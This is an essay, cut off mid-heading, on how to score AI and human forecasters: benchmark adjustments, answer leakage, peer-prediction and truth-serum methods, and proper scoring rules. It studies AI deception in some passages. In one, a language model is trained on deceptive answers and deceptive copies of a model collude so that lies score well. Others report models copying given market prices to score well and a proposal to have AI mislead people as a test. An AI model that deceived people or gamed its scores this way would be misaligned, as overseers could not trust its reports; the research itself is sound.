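The calculation assumes that both forecasters answered the same questions. On ForecastBench, new AI systems and the superforecasters of 2024 usually didn't, so their raw averages depend on the questions as well as the forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gets only questions for which the correct probability is 95%, and another gets only questions for which it is 60%. If both always report the correct probability, the first will average 0.0475 and the second 0.24, which makes the first look five times better even though neither made a mistake.

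The organizers therefore adjust scores for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A forecaster who matches that price gets 0, and one who beats it gets a negative number. The superforecasters' average Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.083 and the market price's was 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the organizers use a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. Suppose forecasters A and B share no questions, but each shares some with C. If A beat C by 0.03 and B beat C by 0.02, the model estimates that A is 0.01 better than B. This could be wrong if C is better at the kind of question it shared with A than at the kind it shared with B. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5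 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them relied entirely on other AI models.

Adjustment is still much better than using raw scores. In the organizers' simulations, Dominus reports, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for the raw Brier ranking. Dominus also found a bias on market questions. When the market price's Brier score is 0.10 higher, other forecasters' scores are only about 0.067 higher on average, so forecasters who get hard questions look better than they should. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted score by less than 0.001.

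The leaderboard then converts the result to a scale that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced in 2026. If $B$ is a forecaster's average Brier score after adjustment, the *Brier Index* is

$$100\,(1-\sqrt{B}).$$

On this index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. A reader pointed out that, for a single question, the index is the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, reversed so that higher is better. Scoring by the absolute gap rewards exaggerated forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the index is not proper. The rankings are unaffected because the organizers average the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

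The index can also change when the forecasts don't, so only indexes from the same date are comparable. Before converting an adjusted score to the index, the organizers add back the average difficulty of the current pool of questions. As the market questions became harder, the superforecasters' index on them fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, while their adjusted score stayed the same.

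### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, published *Not So Fast* about a week after the parity announcement. It has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its main objection is sound. ForecastBench compares forecasts that people made in July 2024 with those of AI systems that keep improving. According to Good Judgment, those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites a randomized trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

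Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute gave "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" as an example of a market question. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks for which there is little data. A system could match people on questions like the Messi one without matching them on the questions these clients ask.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already listed the baseline's age as a caveat and planned to question superforecasters again in fall 2026. Its median combines many forecasts, which gives people some of the benefit of teamwork but cannot replace discussion.

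FutureEval offers a better reply because it recruits Pros every season. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's report that Pros had led every quarterly competition "by a large margin". But in September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the Pros had won only narrowly in spring, and the summer result was even closer. An out-of-date human baseline therefore cannot fully explain the near tie. However, the Pros are not Good Judgment's teams, and FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so neither benchmark tests the service that Good Judgment sells.

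Good Judgment prefers a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates. An AI system did about as well as the market at predicting the Federal Reserve's decisions from November 2024 onwards, while Good Judgment says its superforecasters consistently beat the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut, which did happen, and the AI system at one point gave less than 90%. But the Federal Reserve normally announces eight rate decisions a year, so the test covered only about 14 decisions. Saying 100% instead of 90% improves the Brier score by 0.01 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.19 when it doesn't.

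### Copying the market price

ForecastBench's main leaderboard gives forecasters a recent price for each market question, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted exactly the price it was given.

Dominus measured how much the price matters, using some simple models that the organizers run both with and without it. Without the price, these models scored about 51.5 on the Brier Index, close to the 50 that anyone can get by always forecasting 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but their own reasoning made the forecast worse, since they would have scored about 70.9 by copying the price.

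Dominus then tested 527 forecasters, counting each version of a system separately. On market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly did better after allowing for the number of tests. This allowance is needed because, among hundreds of forecasters with no real advantage, a few will look good by luck.

The superforecasters and a Cassi system came closest. Considered alone, each did better than the price by more than luck would easily explain, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus thinks it is fair to consider them alone because others had singled them out before the analysis. If so, there is some evidence that both add information to the price, but little about which adds more.

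Dominus also made the comparison harder by testing forecasters against the price on the day their forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt. A forecaster who improved slightly on the old price could still do worse than the new one. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 beat the old price, though some of those forecasters may have looked up a newer one.

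Human forecasters saw the market prices too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Agreeing with a price doesn't prove that a forecaster copied it, since good forecasters working separately often agree.

None of this contradicts premise 3 as stated. If the price is a good probability, a system that copies it reports a good probability and deserves its score. But we can't infer from that score that the system would do equally well on a question with no market, such as whether a particular company's new factory will open on time. To find that out, we have to withhold the price, as the organizers do on a separate leaderboard, or measure only how much the system improves on it.

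Trading is another way to measure the improvement, because a system that only agrees with the market price has no reason to expect a profit. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes him, but the account is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

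### Tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often test systems on questions that have already resolved, having them forecast as if it were still an earlier date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two ways the answer can leak. In *feature leakage*, the system receives information from after that date, for example from a news page that an editor later updated. In *parametric leakage*, the model learned the outcome during training.

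Developers can limit parametric leakage by using only events that occurred after a model's training cutoff date. But Karger and colleagues warn that estimates of that date may be wrong, and that later rounds of training can add newer information.

The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Suppose a tester in December 2026 collects resolved questions, including some that asked whether an event would happen before 2030. Most of those could have resolved that early only if the event happened. A system that detects this pattern can predict "yes" without any information about the subject.

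A proper scoring rule does not protect against leaked answers, because it gives a probability the same score whether the forecaster predicted the outcome or already knew it. Some tests on past events still have some value, and the *Financial Times* tried to control for what its AI system could already know. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as asking about future events, collecting the predictions and scoring them as the events resolve.

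ForecastBench and FutureEval both work this way, so leaked outcomes can't explain their recent results. But this method is slow. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a new system to its main leaderboard, and the superforecasters' ten-year forecasts from 2024 won't resolve until 2034. A developer who wants to choose between two versions of a system this week will probably still use past questions. Leakage can distort even that comparison, because the version better at finding leaked answers will look like the better forecaster.

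## Questions that resolve late or never

According to premise 1 of the scoring argument, a well-posed factual question gets an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Organizers of forecasting tournaments choose questions like this, and most of those resolve within months. Many of the questions that governments and companies most want answered don't meet the premise, for various reasons.

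### Why some questions have no outcome

Vague wording is the easiest problem to fix. "Will relations between the United States and China improve next year?" has no clear answer if trade grows while the two navies have more near-collisions. A forecaster can ask about the value of trade instead, but that doesn't help someone who wanted to know about the risk of war.

People can still disagree about criteria that looked specific. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Under the rules, a consensus of credible reporting would settle the question. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Trading eventually passed $200 million. Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, UMA, who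 chose "no". Everyone had seen the photographs, so the dispute was only about what counts as a suit. Token holders who vote with the majority earn rewards and the others lose a little of their stake, so a voter who thought it was a suit but expected the rest to vote "no" had a reason to vote "no" too.

A forecasting site can also annul a question, withdrawing it without an answer. This is often fair to the forecasters, but it can distort their record. Suppose 100 questions ask whether a ceasefire will start by some date, the correct probability is 30% each time, and 30 ceasefires start. In ten of those cases people argue about whether the ceasefire counts, and the site annuls the question. Only 20 of the remaining 90 questions, or 22%, resolve as yes, so a forecaster who correctly said 30% appears to have forecast too high. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026),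 a public collection of human and AI forecasts, keeps annulled questions visible beside the resolved ones, so readers can at least see which questions were withdrawn.

Other questions have a definite answer that nobody will ever observe. It either rained on the site of present-day Chicago on March 3, 1412, or it didn't, but no gauge was there to measure it. Sometimes one person knows the answer and nobody else can check it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of how often a product breaks down, which only its owners know unless they choose to share it.

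We also never observe what would have happened under a choice nobody made. If a patient has knee surgery and walks well a year later, we can't see how the same knee would have healed without it. A randomized trial can settle a related question. If surgeons operate on a random half of 1,000 patients, forecasters can predict the recovery rate in each half and be scored on both. But a government can't run such a trial on whether to sign a treaty. The bets in Hanson's futarchy have the same problem, since traders get a refund on the policy that the town rejects and their forecasts about it are never scored.

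Finally, some outcomes are decades away. A forecaster who estimates the chance of human extinction by 2100 will probably not live to see the score, so the score is a weak incentive. Extinction has a further problem, because if it happens there will be nobody to compute the score. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is $p$ and reports $r$. The only Brier penalty anyone could ever impose is $r^2$, in the case where humanity survives, so the expected penalty is

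$$(1-p)\,r^2.$$

This is lowest at $r=0$, whatever the forecaster believes. A strictly proper scoring rule loses its effect here because only one of the two outcomes can ever be scored.

Researchers have proposed several ways to assess a forecaster's report when the outcome is missing. These methods compare the report with other people's reports or with the forecaster's own answers to related questions.

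### Predicting another person's report

Miller and colleagues wanted honest reviews of things like restaurants, films and grant proposals. Their method, *peer prediction*, works as follows:

1. A customer tries a product and reports whether the experience was good or bad.
2. A program uses that report to calculate the probability that another customer will report a good experience.
3. The program scores this probability with a proper scoring rule, treating the other customer's report as the outcome.

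In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives 85% of customers a good experience, and a low-quality one gives 45%. After a bad experience, a customer should think the product is probably low-quality, but the chance that the next customer has a good experience is still 54%. After a good experience, that chance is 71%.

If the program simply paid people for agreeing, a customer with a bad experience should report a good one, because 54% of other customers will. With the logarithmic score, this customer's expected penalty is 0.69 for an honest report and 0.76 for a false one. The program already accounts for good experiences being common, so the customer gains nothing by favoring the popular answer.

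This reasoning assumes that the other customer is honest. Honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that nobody can gain by changing their behavior alone. But there are other equilibria, such as everyone always reporting a good experience. Each report then leads the program to predict another good report with 71% probability, and the prediction always comes true. The penalty is 0.34, compared with an average of 0.63 when everyone is honest, so all the customers do better by ignoring the product. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, cite experiments in which people ended up in dishonest equilibria more often than in the honest one.

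Miller and colleagues suggest defenses against collusion. The organizer can wait until all the reports are in, then randomly choose whose reports to compare, and can look for suspicious patterns. If each customer's reward comes out of another customer's payment, the group can't profit from colluding.

These defenses don't help when people honestly share a mistake. Suppose most wine drinkers enjoy whatever has an expensive label. Their reports predict each other very well and earn good scores, but contain little information about the wine. A drinker who can taste that an expensive bottle is bad may still score best by praising it, because the next drinker probably will. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem with employees who know both how good a plan is and what the boss will think of it. An employee scored on predicting the boss's report has a reason to become a yes-man. As Liu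 and Chen put it, a peer-prediction score measures how a report correlates with other reports, not the report's quality.

### Answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, which he published in 2004, can reward a minority answer. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If $x$ is the actual share who gave an answer and $\bar y$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, the answer scores

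$$\ln\frac{x}{\bar y}.$$

Higher is better here. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Sixty choose Sydney and expect 90% of people to agree. Forty choose Canberra but know that Sydney is a common mistake, and expect 70% to choose it. The geometric mean of the predictions for Canberra is about 16%, well below the actual 40%, so "Canberra" scores 0.95. "Sydney" scores −0.30 because fewer people chose it than the group predicted. If the answer score and the prediction score count equally, the totals are 0.92 for the people who chose Canberra and −0.62 for those who chose Sydney.

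Honest answers raise a person's expected score because our own opinions are evidence about other people's. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others think it is, so they should expect it to be more common than the group predicts on average. The argument holds only if the group is large and its members started from the same beliefs and drew sensible conclusions from their own opinions.

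However, the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. Suppose 10% of people believe the Moon landings were faked and expect 30% of people to agree, while the other 90% expect 5% to believe it. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 6%, which is less than 10%, so the conspiracy theory is surprisingly common. It scores 0.51, and the correct answer scores −0.02. Both groups reported their opinions honestly, but the scheme rewarded the group that was wrong. If instead everyone shares an error and expects everyone else to share it, no answer is surprisingly common and everyone's answer scores zero.

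### Correcting for an unreliable outcome

Sometimes we have a usually accurate stand-in for the outcome. For example, a satellite might report whether it rained in a valley with no rain gauge. We might know from valleys with gauges that the satellite misses 20% of wet days and reports rain on 20% of dry ones.

We can't just score forecasts against the satellite. If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, the chance that the satellite reports rain is

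$$0.7\times 0.8 + 0.3\times 0.2 = 0.62,$$

so the forecaster's best report would be 62%.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this bias by adjusting the scores. Let $e_1$ be the chance that the stand-in wrongly says no when the event happened, and $e_0$ the chance that it wrongly says yes when the event didn't happen. If $S$ is any strictly proper rule, a report $r$ gets one of two adjusted scores, depending on whether the stand-in says yes or no:

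$$R(r,\text{yes}) = \frac{(1-e_0)\,S(r,1) - e_1\,S(r,0)}{1-e_1-e_0},$$

$$R(r,\text{no}) = \frac{(1-e_1)\,S(r,0) - e_0\,S(r,1)}{1-e_1-e_0}.$$

To check that this works, suppose the event happened. The stand-in says yes with probability $1-e_1$ and no with probability $e_1$. Weighting the two scores by these probabilities, the terms in $S(r,0)$ cancel and we are left with

$$\frac{(1-e_1)(1-e_0) - e_1e_0}{1-e_1-e_0}\,S(r,1) = S(r,1).$$

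The numerator multiplies out to $1-e_1-e_0$ and cancels the denominator. The same steps give $S(r,0)$ if the event didn't happen. On average, the forecaster gets the same score that the real outcome would have given, so honest reporting gives the best expected score because $S$ is proper.

With the satellite's 20% error rates and the Brier score, a 70% forecast gets

$$R(0.7,\text{yes}) = \frac{0.8\times 0.09 - 0.2\times 0.49}{0.6} \approx -0.043,$$

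$$R(0.7,\text{no}) = \frac{0.8\times 0.49 - 0.2\times 0.09}{0.6} \approx 0.623.$$

If it really rained, the average adjusted score is $0.8\times(-0.043) + 0.2\times 0.623 = 0.09$. If it stayed dry, the average is 0.49. These are the ordinary Brier scores for a 70% forecast. A single adjusted score is harder to interpret and can fall outside the usual range, as the negative one does.

The correction makes scores noisier. If the true chance of rain is 70%, the adjusted score of a 70% forecast has about three times the variance of the ordinary score, so measuring the average equally well takes about three times as many days. With 40% error rates, it takes about 30 times as many. At 50%, the stand-in is no better than a coin toss, and no correction is possible because the denominator is zero.

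For many questions there is no equivalent of the other valleys, so nobody knows the error rates. Liu and colleagues estimate them from the forecasters' own reports. They turn each forecast into a yes or no by a random draw, so that a 70% forecast becomes a yes 70% of the time. Then they count how often one forecaster says yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. If the event happens with probability $p$, these three rates should be

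$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha &= p(1-e_1) + (1-p)e_0,\\
\beta &= p(1-e_1)^2 + (1-p)e_0^2,\\
\gamma &= p(1-e_1)^3 + (1-p)e_0^3.
\end{aligned}$$

There are three equations and three unknowns, but solving them also requires knowing whether the event happens more or less than half the time. Without that, we couldn't tell honest forecasters from forecasters who all report the opposite of what they think.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and three observers each make independent errors 20% of the time. Any one observer will report rain on 38% of days, any two will both report it on 22%, and all three will report it on 15.92%. From these three figures, we can solve for the 30% chance of rain and the 20% error rates without a rain gauge.

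Now suppose all three observers copy the same satellite. They always agree, so all three rates are 38%. The equations then give error rates of zero and a 38% chance of rain, even though the observers share the satellite's errors. As a result, someone who says 38% every day will score better than someone who correctly says 30%.

Liu and colleagues assume that, once we know the true outcome, one forecaster's information tells us nothing more about another's. They think some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when nobody can check the truth. On 14 sets of human forecasts, their scoring method measured people's accuracy better than earlier peer-prediction methods did. But forecasters who read the same newspapers, or language models trained on the same internet text, are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

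### Training language models without answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate and often much weaker model, the "expert", estimates how probable each answer is. To score answer $A$, the expert first estimates the probability of another model's answer $B$ without seeing $A$, and then again after reading it. The score is the improvement:

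$$\ln P(B \mid A) - \ln P(B).$$

The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help you predict other people's answers, including their mistakes, much more than someone who doesn't.

The training experiment used about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues first damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. They trained on 120,000 such pairs without using the correct answers. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct ratings of the answers by a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

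A weak expert can be useful because it depends more on what it reads. Qiu and colleagues compare it to a juror who can't solve the case alone and must rely on an informant. The gap between the scores of honest and dishonest informants is wider because the juror is helped a lot by the truth and harmed a lot by deception. Direct judging did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

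A strong expert can make peer prediction fail. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct. The participants were models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency-based method | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
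| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that even useful scores tend to have a low correlation with a right-or-wrong label. But with the largest expert the correlation was negative, so training on those scores would tend to favor wrong answers. They recommend testing several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it depends on real outcomes again, and it assumes that the best expert on checkable questions is also the best on uncheckable ones.

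The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for questions about politics or strategy, which have less in common with mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of liars among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when there was one liar and better when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers usually scored better, although the results were mixed with three liars. The theory behind the method covers only one model lying alone. If several copies of a model learned the same falsehood in training, they would resemble the deceptive majority without intending to deceive.

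### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Another substitute, which requires only one forecaster, is to check whether the forecasts obey the rules of probability. We can do this today even if the events are a century away. For example, the chance that a city floods by 2050 can't be higher than the chance that it floods by 2100. The chance that it floods and then moves its port can't be higher than the chance that it floods.

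De Finetti proved that whenever forecasts break the rules of probability, some consistent set of forecasts has a better (lower) total Brier score whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and a dry day a 40% chance, which add up to 110%. Lowering both by five points, to 65% and 35%, improves the total score from 0.25 to 0.245 if it rains and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it doesn't, so we can tell that the new forecasts are better without knowing the weather.

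The checks can link distant questions to near ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain treaty collapses by 2030. They say they would then put the chance of a nuclear war by 2100 at 30%, and otherwise at 2%. Their forecast today has to be

$$0.5\times 0.30 + 0.5\times 0.02 = 0.16.$$

If they say 5%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, though the check can't show which.

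Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models whose forecasts were more consistent also tended to get better Brier scores once the events resolved, so consistency can be a useful sign of skill before then. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, however, the consistency-based method was a weak guide to correctness, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.15.

However, consistent forecasts can be badly wrong. The man in the desert town who expected rain on 70% of days would pass every consistency check if he also gave a dry day 30% and derived all his other forecasts from these numbers. Training a model only for consistency could produce similarly bad forecasts. Inconsistent forecasts can always be improved, but checking for consistency doesn't involve comparing any forecast with what actually happens.

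### What happened to forecasts from 2022

None of these substitutes can show that a group of forecasters is right about the distant future, but we might look at the same people's record on nearer questions. The largest effort of this kind began with a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants had incentives to forecast well and to argue persuasively.

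*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's view. If they had disagreed about next week's weather, a few days of outcomes would have shown whether either side was clearly wrong.

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had performed about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. The first three rows cover language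 models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The last covers a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems achieved that July.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
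| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the logarithmic score is 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the specialists. Both are worse than the 0.69 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. If we multiply each group's four probabilities together, as in the test for comparing two experts, the specialists' product is about 65 times as large as the superforecasters'.

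A single fact, that AI improved faster than people expected, explains all four results. Someone who happened to be optimistic about AI in 2022 would have done well on every row. Four independent questions would have given strong evidence, but this comparison gives much less, perhaps not much more than a single question would.

These results are also hard to apply to the long-range forecasts. The specialists predicted AI progress more accurately, which might be a reason to give more weight to their greater concern about AI, but a person can correctly predict that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong about whether it will be dangerous. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the overall record gives no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts.

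### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

A forecaster with an excellent record on one-year questions can still be badly wrong about the next fifty years, because a small yearly error can compound into a large one. Suppose that a certain kind of war has a 3% chance of starting each year, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. On a one-year question, this mistake adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty, and it would take about 1,100 independent yearly questions for a typical 95% interval for the added penalty to exclude zero. Over 50 years, the correct probability of at least one war is about 78%, while the forecaster would say 39%, and the mistake adds about 0.15 to the expected penalty.

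Conversely, someone may know little about which month a government will fall but understand the slow changes that make it likely to fall eventually. Whether the two abilities go together depends on the people and the subject, and can't be worked out by mathematics alone.

In 2023, Philip Tetlock and co-authors published one of the few direct tests of long-range forecasting, scoring predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter forecasts. This suggests that an advantage at short range can carry over to longer ranges within the same subject. But the study covered only two subjects, both slow to change, so it is weak evidence about something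 that changes as fast as AI.

A better test would follow the same forecasters on the same subjects for decades and check whether those with the best one-year scores also had the best ten-year scores. It would need varied subjects, because a hundred forecasts about one country in 2050 may all depend on whether it has a civil war. The ten-year forecasts on ForecastBench will provide some of this evidence in 2034, but people choosing between forecasters today don't have it.

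Another approach is to look for early events that should change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

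Such questions help explain a disagreement, but they can hardly resolve one this large. To raise someone's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 from 0.12% to 20%, an event would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Few events by 2030 could be that informative. Even if one happened and a skeptic changed their mind, we would know in 2030 who had predicted it, but not whether the skeptic had drawn the right conclusion about 2100.

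In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that people usually get better feedback on building technology than on understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy. An engineer can see whether a new machine works, but it is much harder to measure whether someone correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. Finnveden expects AI developers to have plenty of data for training models on questions about the next day's news, less for questions about the next 1 to 12 months, and no real outcomes to train on beyond a year.

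Finnveden thinks developers will have to rely on human feedback for those longer forecasts. A model can then earn reward by sounding convincing, which is the weakness that the scoring argument was supposed to avoid. He proposes using forecasts about the next 1 to 12 months as a "lab". Researchers would find out which kinds of argument lead people to accurate forecasts, then teach people to reward the same kinds of argument on longer questions. He wants lessons that people can understand, such as how far to trust analogies, because nobody can judge whether an unexplained trick will still work over 30 years. He also suggests having some AI systems try to mislead people as subtly as they can. If people then make terrible forecasts about the coming year, they should assume that a deceptive AI could also fool them about the coming decades.

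Longer tests may be possible with models that know nothing about recent history. Finnveden imagines training a capable model without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years and asking it to forecast what came next. Researchers could then score 30-year forecasts without waiting 30 years. There isn't enough old text to train such a model for the longer periods, so developers would have to generate much of the training data with modern models, which might leak knowledge of later events. If researchers could prevent that, they could measure directly whether the methods that work best over one year also work best over thirty, at least for the period of history they chose.

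## Choosing among proper scoring rules

Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, and two of them can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose an events company puts on ten outdoor concerts, and nine of them stay dry. Ada gave every concert a 99% chance of staying dry, and Bruno gave every concert an 80% chance. Their average scores, beside those of someone who said 90% every time, are:

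| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (99%) | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| Bruno (80%) | 0.100 | 0.362 |
| 90% every time | 0.090 | 0.325 |

Ada has the better Brier score, but Bruno has the better logarithmic score. In hindsight, the best constant forecast was 90%. Ada was nine percentage points off and Bruno was ten, and the Brier score adds a penalty equal to the square of that distance. Under the logarithmic score, the one wet concert added 4.61 to Ada's penalty, more than Bruno's total of 3.62 for all ten concerts.

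*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports that different proper rules often rank forecasts differently in practice, and finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to the others. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) shows that the popular rules agree on a single yes/no question, because they all give the better score to whoever gave the higher probability to what happened. Disagreements like Ada and Bruno's appear once we average over several questions.

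### Which mistakes count

The company can hire a stage cover for \$500. Rain on an uncovered stage costs it \$10,000, so it should skip the cover only if the chance of a dry day is above 95%. If it follows Ada, it never hires the cover and loses \$10,000 on the wet day. If it follows Bruno, it hires the cover ten times and pays \$5,000.

If the cover costs \$1,500 instead, the threshold falls to 85%. Following Ada still costs \$10,000, but following Bruno costs \$15,000. Bruno's forecasts are better for anyone with a threshold between 90% and 99%, and Ada's are better for thresholds between 80% and 90%. At any other threshold, both lead to the same decisions.

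Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that this connection between scores and decisions is general. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of losses from decisions with different thresholds. Suppose a person acts when the forecast is above some threshold $c$, and scale the stakes so that the costs of the two possible mistakes add up to 1. Acting when the event doesn't happen then costs $c$, and failing to act when it does happen costs $1-c$. If $m(c)$ is the weight on threshold $c$, the penalties for a report $r$ are

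$$S(r,1) = \int_r^1 (1-c)\,m(c)\,dc, \qquad S(r,0) = \int_0^r c\,m(c)\,dc.$$

If the event happens, everyone whose threshold is above $r$ loses by failing to act. If it doesn't happen, everyone whose threshold is below $r$ loses by acting. The integrals add up these losses.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. A weight of $1/(c(1-c))$ gives the logarithmic score, since $(1-c)\,m(c)$ is then $1/c$, which integrates to $-\ln r$ from $r$ to 1. The logarithmic score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 8 at 85%, 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%. The Brier score therefore counts Ada's bad advice to a company with a 95% threshold and Bruno's bad advice to one with an 85% threshold equally, while the logarithmic score counts Ada's much more heavily.

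A convex curve generates each proper rule, and the weight at each threshold is the curve's second derivative there, which measures how sharply it bends. The building firm that shared its profit with its forecaster put all the weight on one threshold, 30%, so its curve bends only there.

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) argues that we should choose a rule based on the decisions we expect to face. The weight on a threshold should reflect how likely we are to face a decision there and how much would be at stake. The Brier score suits someone who considers every threshold equally likely and equally important. For the chance that your house burns down, something closer to the logarithmic score makes sense, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% affects how much you would pay for insurance. The logarithmic score isn't a perfect fit, though, since hardly anyone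 would act differently on a chance of one in a million than on a chance of one in ten million.

For rain, Levinstein suggests the *spherical score*. As a penalty, it is one minus

$$\frac{\text{probability given to what happened}}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}}.$$

This rule puts the most weight on thresholds near 50%, where he thinks most decisions about umbrellas and picnics lie. Ada scores 0.099 under it and Bruno 0.103.

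In medicine, people sometimes know the range of relevant thresholds. Suppose doctors offer a scan when the chance of disease passes a threshold, which varies by patient from 5% to 20%. A hospital could score forecasts by counting only the mistakes that matter at those thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that the resulting rule is proper but not strictly proper. A system that believes the chance is 40% would score just as well by reporting 90%, because the patient gets the scan either way. The false report does no harm if doctors use the forecast only to decide on scans, but it could if they also use it to decide on surgery.

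*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes that a hospital instead choose the weights by fixing how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, then averaging over how common the disease might be among its patients. Doctors who disagree about how much worse a missed disease is will still get different scores, and patients' outcomes can't show which of them is right.

### Arguments for one rule

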